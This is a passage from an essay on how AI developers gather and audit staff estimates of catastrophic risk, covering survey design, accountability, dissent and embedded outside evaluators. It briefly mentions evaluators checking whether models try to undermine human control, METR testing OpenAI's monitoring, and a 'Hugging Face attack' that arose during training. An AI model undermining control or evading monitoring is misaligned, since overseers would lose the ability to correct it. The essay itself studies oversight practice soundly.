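The protection makes the estimate less precise. If 31% of employees sincerely believe that a model has reached a threshold, a plain survey of 16 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. With the coin, the company would need to survey about 68 people to match that precision.

Full anonymity also makes it impossible to ask people what they meant. Some of the Opus 4.6 respondents seem to have misread the question, and those mistakes would have gone uncorrected in an anonymous survey. Instead, an outsider can hold the list of names, question people and pass on only their corrected answers.

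The interviewer should recheck high and low answers alike, because rechecking only the high ones biases the total downward. Interviewing everyone is the surest method, but interviewing a random sample takes less time and still allows a correction for the whole group. If the people in the sample raise their estimates by two points on average after a clarifying conversation, the analyst adds two points to the whole group's average. The interviewer should use the same script with everyone, and preferably not know the first answers, because sounding surprised only at high answers can undo the benefit.

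### What estimators should have to justify

Anonymity conflicts with accountability, because nobody can ask an anonymous expert to explain her estimate. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, and cares more about people's reasoning than their conclusions. People tend to shift toward the audience's views if they know them, and to look for justifications if they have already committed to an opinion.

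The Opus 4.6 survey did poorly by these standards because its wording hinted at the result Anthropic expected, and the company questioned five respondents only after they had answered. It would have come closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend if Anthropic had told all respondents at the start that an outside reviewer would ask some of them for their reasons.

The preference for judging process over outcome has an exception. In a ten-month forecasting tournament that Tetlock and colleagues described in 2017, more than a thousand forecasters were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Those accountable for accuracy outperformed those accountable for reasoning. Those accountable for both also outperformed the reasoning group, and they shared their knowledge more effectively than the accuracy group.

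Those forecasters soon learned whether they were right. If an employee correctly puts the risk of a release at 0.2%, there will be no catastrophe in 998 cases out of 1,000, and a manager who judges her by the outcome will usually think she was too worried. Judging her this way would teach her to report lower numbers. It makes more sense to judge her catastrophe estimates by the reasoning behind them, and her forecasts of bugs or broken safeguards by what happens. Accountability for process fails when staff learn to write impressive justifications for a number they chose beforehand.

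### Dissent that reaches the decision-maker

The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued that the weather was too cold for the rubber seals. Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F, but its managers then reversed the recommendation. The commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition.

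One safeguard is for the company to attach every dissenting estimate, with its reasons, to the figure that goes to the decision-maker. If nine people say 0.05% and one says 2%, the chief executive should see the 2% and the name of someone who can explain it. An average of 0.245% or a median of 0.05% would hide the disagreement. This takes extra work, because someone has to investigate even mistaken dissents. The measure fails if people stop dissenting because everyone can see who they are, or if the executive learns to expect one dissent per release and stops reading them.

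Anthropic has published something close to a recorded second opinion. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the company's misalignment risk very low but not fully negligible. They published it with two reviews, one by METR and one by two colleagues at Anthropic. Anthropic's August 2026 report included a review by Claude, which according to Mowshowitz raised a concern about the company's argument that its tests remain informative. Claude has no salary to lose, but Anthropic both trained it and wrote the report.

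Complaint channels may not cover disagreements about a risk estimate. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* describes an anonymous line, open since April 2024, for employees to report possible violations of law or policy. An employee who thinks the risk is 2% when the official estimate is 0.2% may have no violation to report.

Even a good channel won't help if people are afraid to use it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. An employee who believes the account has a reason to keep a high estimate to herself,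 even if the account is wrong.

### The Opus 4.6 survey, redesigned

Several of these measures would fit into the staff survey that Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4.6. METR recommended some of them after its review, and the others follow from the evidence above.

| Original survey | Redesigned survey | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Title and introduction about ruling ASL-4 in or out; heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" | "Survey on research with Opus 4.6", with neutral headings | METR |
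| Lowest answer "<50%" | Any percentage from 0 to 100 | METR |
| 16 people | 60 people | METR asked for more; the number is added |
| Little detail about access | Each person's hours of use and tools | METR |
| Anthropic contacts the five people with high answers | An outsider interviews 15 people, chosen at random | Added |
| Anthropic knows who gave which answer | Only the outsider knows | Added |
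| No rule for counting answers | A rule fixed before the survey | Added |

METR proposed adding an option such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%, as an alternative to free percentages. It criticized the selective follow-up but did not propose a replacement. It also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's scaffolding, but the risk report omitted that word, which slightly overstated the result. Publishing the exact question would prevent this.

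The main question could read: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher here?" Suppose 40 people answer 2%, 15 answer 10% and 5 answer 60%. The 55 people who answered 2% or 10% would all have given the same answer on the original form, but the redesigned form separates them and gives an overall mean of 8.8%.

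Suppose Anthropic decides in advance to treat the threshold as reached if the mean estimate is above 10%, the cutoff for a developer that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. The mean of the first answers is below 10%. The outsider then interviews her 15 people, who raise their estimates by two points on average, bringing the corrected mean to 10.8%. If individual changes vary by about eight points, the correction has a standard error of about two points and could easily be due to chance. Anthropic therefore has to specify beforehand whether it will use the original or the corrected mean. Otherwise it could choose whichever it liked better.

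If one in five respondents had misread the question, the random sample would include at least one of them 98% of the time. If each person tried the model for two hours, the exercise would take perhaps 130 hours of staff time. It would also give many more people access to an unreleased model, which is a security risk.

Improving survey questions doesn't help when respondents lack the knowledge to answer them. METR especially doubted that employees who have spent little time with a model can judge the most it could do with better tools. If the survey records employees' hours of use, analysts can at least check whether experienced users give different answers. METR also recommended looking beyond surveys, for example by tracking how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on different parts of its research.

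### Reviewers have interests too

An outside reviewer doesn't receive an employee's salary or launch bonus. But she needs information that only the company can provide, and the company can set conditions on her access to it.

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 argument under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication, but it did neither. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and could tell the public at any point that a review was under way. The official review began on 6 March 2026, after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have affected the release decision.

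The right to announce the review was worth more than it may seem. Suppose 20% of risk reports are unsound. A reviewer criticizes 80% of the unsound reports and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones, and the company vetoes every critical review. If people know that a review took place and it never appears, the probability that the report is unsound is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

If only half of all reports get a review and nobody knows which, the same silence raises the probability only from 20% to 29%. A company can then withhold a bad review without raising much suspicion.

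An unused veto can still influence a review, because the reviewer may soften her criticism to avoid it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its private information. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that its need for good working relationships affected this design and some of its later judgments. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

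A more familiar conflict of interest is financial. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's position resembles that of the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment, who were more willing to approve a company's accounts when they worked for that company.

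### What companies promised in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary and calls for each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

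Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR began to receive "employee-like access" in October and will publish the results of its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space, and can publish without prior approval except for limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. This is a large change from the general veto of the spring, but evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

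OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and examine whether models try to undermine human control.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
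- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessment team and choose which employees they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

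Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Evaluators can often verify a claim about a security flaw by inspecting the system. But if an engineer tells them that she privately puts the risk at 2%, there may be no log or document to confirm it, so OpenAI would decide whether Apollo can publish her estimate.

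None of these agreements, as the companies and evaluators describe them, requires a numerical probability of catastrophe or a check on how the company obtained one. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessments of its "safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator could find those controls sound without seeing a staff survey. METR's assessments at Anthropic come closer, because METR judges the overall risk and has criticized one such survey. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers who sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, although they may do so in words rather than numbers.

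### Separate people for scenarios and probabilities

A reviewer who checks every number in a risk estimate can still miss a disaster that nobody listed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group, made up of writers, imagine disasters in detail, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how large the losses would be. Decision-makers would then combine the results. The groups would repeat the process so that they gradually identify and assess events nobody had thought of.

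Their model for the cost comes from insurance. If N(t) disasters happen by time t and the i-th one costs Z_i, the total loss is

X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest version, the expected loss is the average number of disasters multiplied by the average loss per disaster. A developer can make that figure too low by underestimating either average or by leaving out a kind of disaster.

Suppose a company's staff list four independent ways a release could end in catastrophe and give each a probability of 0.02%. The total is about 0.08%, below a release threshold of 0.1%. Outside writers then think of three more, the underwriters also give each of those 0.02%, and the total rises to about 0.14%. The release would have gone ahead on the staff's list alone, even though they estimated each probability honestly.

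Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that keeping the two groups independent is valuable. Someone who spends a week describing a disaster in vivid detail may come to think it likely, and someone who knows that a long list will delay a release may stop adding to it too soon. Separating the groups could therefore counter both the severity effect and wishful thinking, but nobody has yet tested this on AI risk estimates.

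The example of existing practice is only a partial precedent. To prepare for terrorism claims, the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and gives details down to the wind speed. The government does not ask them to estimate how likely such a bombing is, which is the harder question for AI.

Underwriters also have the least financial incentive to be accurate about the worst outcomes. An insurer can't pay out more than it has, so a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over costs it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. It would never have to pay for human extinction.

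### If insiders know best

The strongest objection to separating estimates from decisions is that employees know the most about a model. They have watched it in training, seen it fail and know which documented safeguards aren't used in practice. Recent incidents support this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model can't examine.

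Better information helps, but it doesn't cancel a shared bias. Suppose insiders typically report a quarter of the true risk and also make individual errors of about a factor of two in either direction. Outsiders have no shared bias, but they know less and are typically off by a factor of five. The typical errors below are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

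| | One person | Average of five people |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | factor of 4.7 | factor of 4.1 |
| Outsiders | factor of 5.0 | factor of 2.1 |

A single insider's estimate is slightly better than a single outsider's, but the average of five outsiders is much better than that of five insiders, because averaging can't remove a bias the insiders share. The outsiders' advantage shrinks if they make the same mistakes as each other, which is likely when they have all read the same documents from the company.

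Insiders can still supply test results, incident logs and objections while other people estimate the probability from that evidence. Or insiders can make their own estimates before they learn the threshold, and outsiders can make theirs from the same evidence. The decision-maker can then investigate any large gap between the two, which could reflect either bias or knowledge that the outsiders lack.

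Giving outsiders the same access as employees narrows the information gap if the outsiders have enough time to use that access. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident initially spent two days at OpenAI, and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers.

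Longer stays bring evaluators closer to the people they are judging. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, a few minutes of getting to know a client did not increase the agents' bias, but an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic may eat lunch with its researchers for a year. Evaluators could rotate between developers before friendships form, but each new team would have to spend its first weeks learning what the last one already knew.
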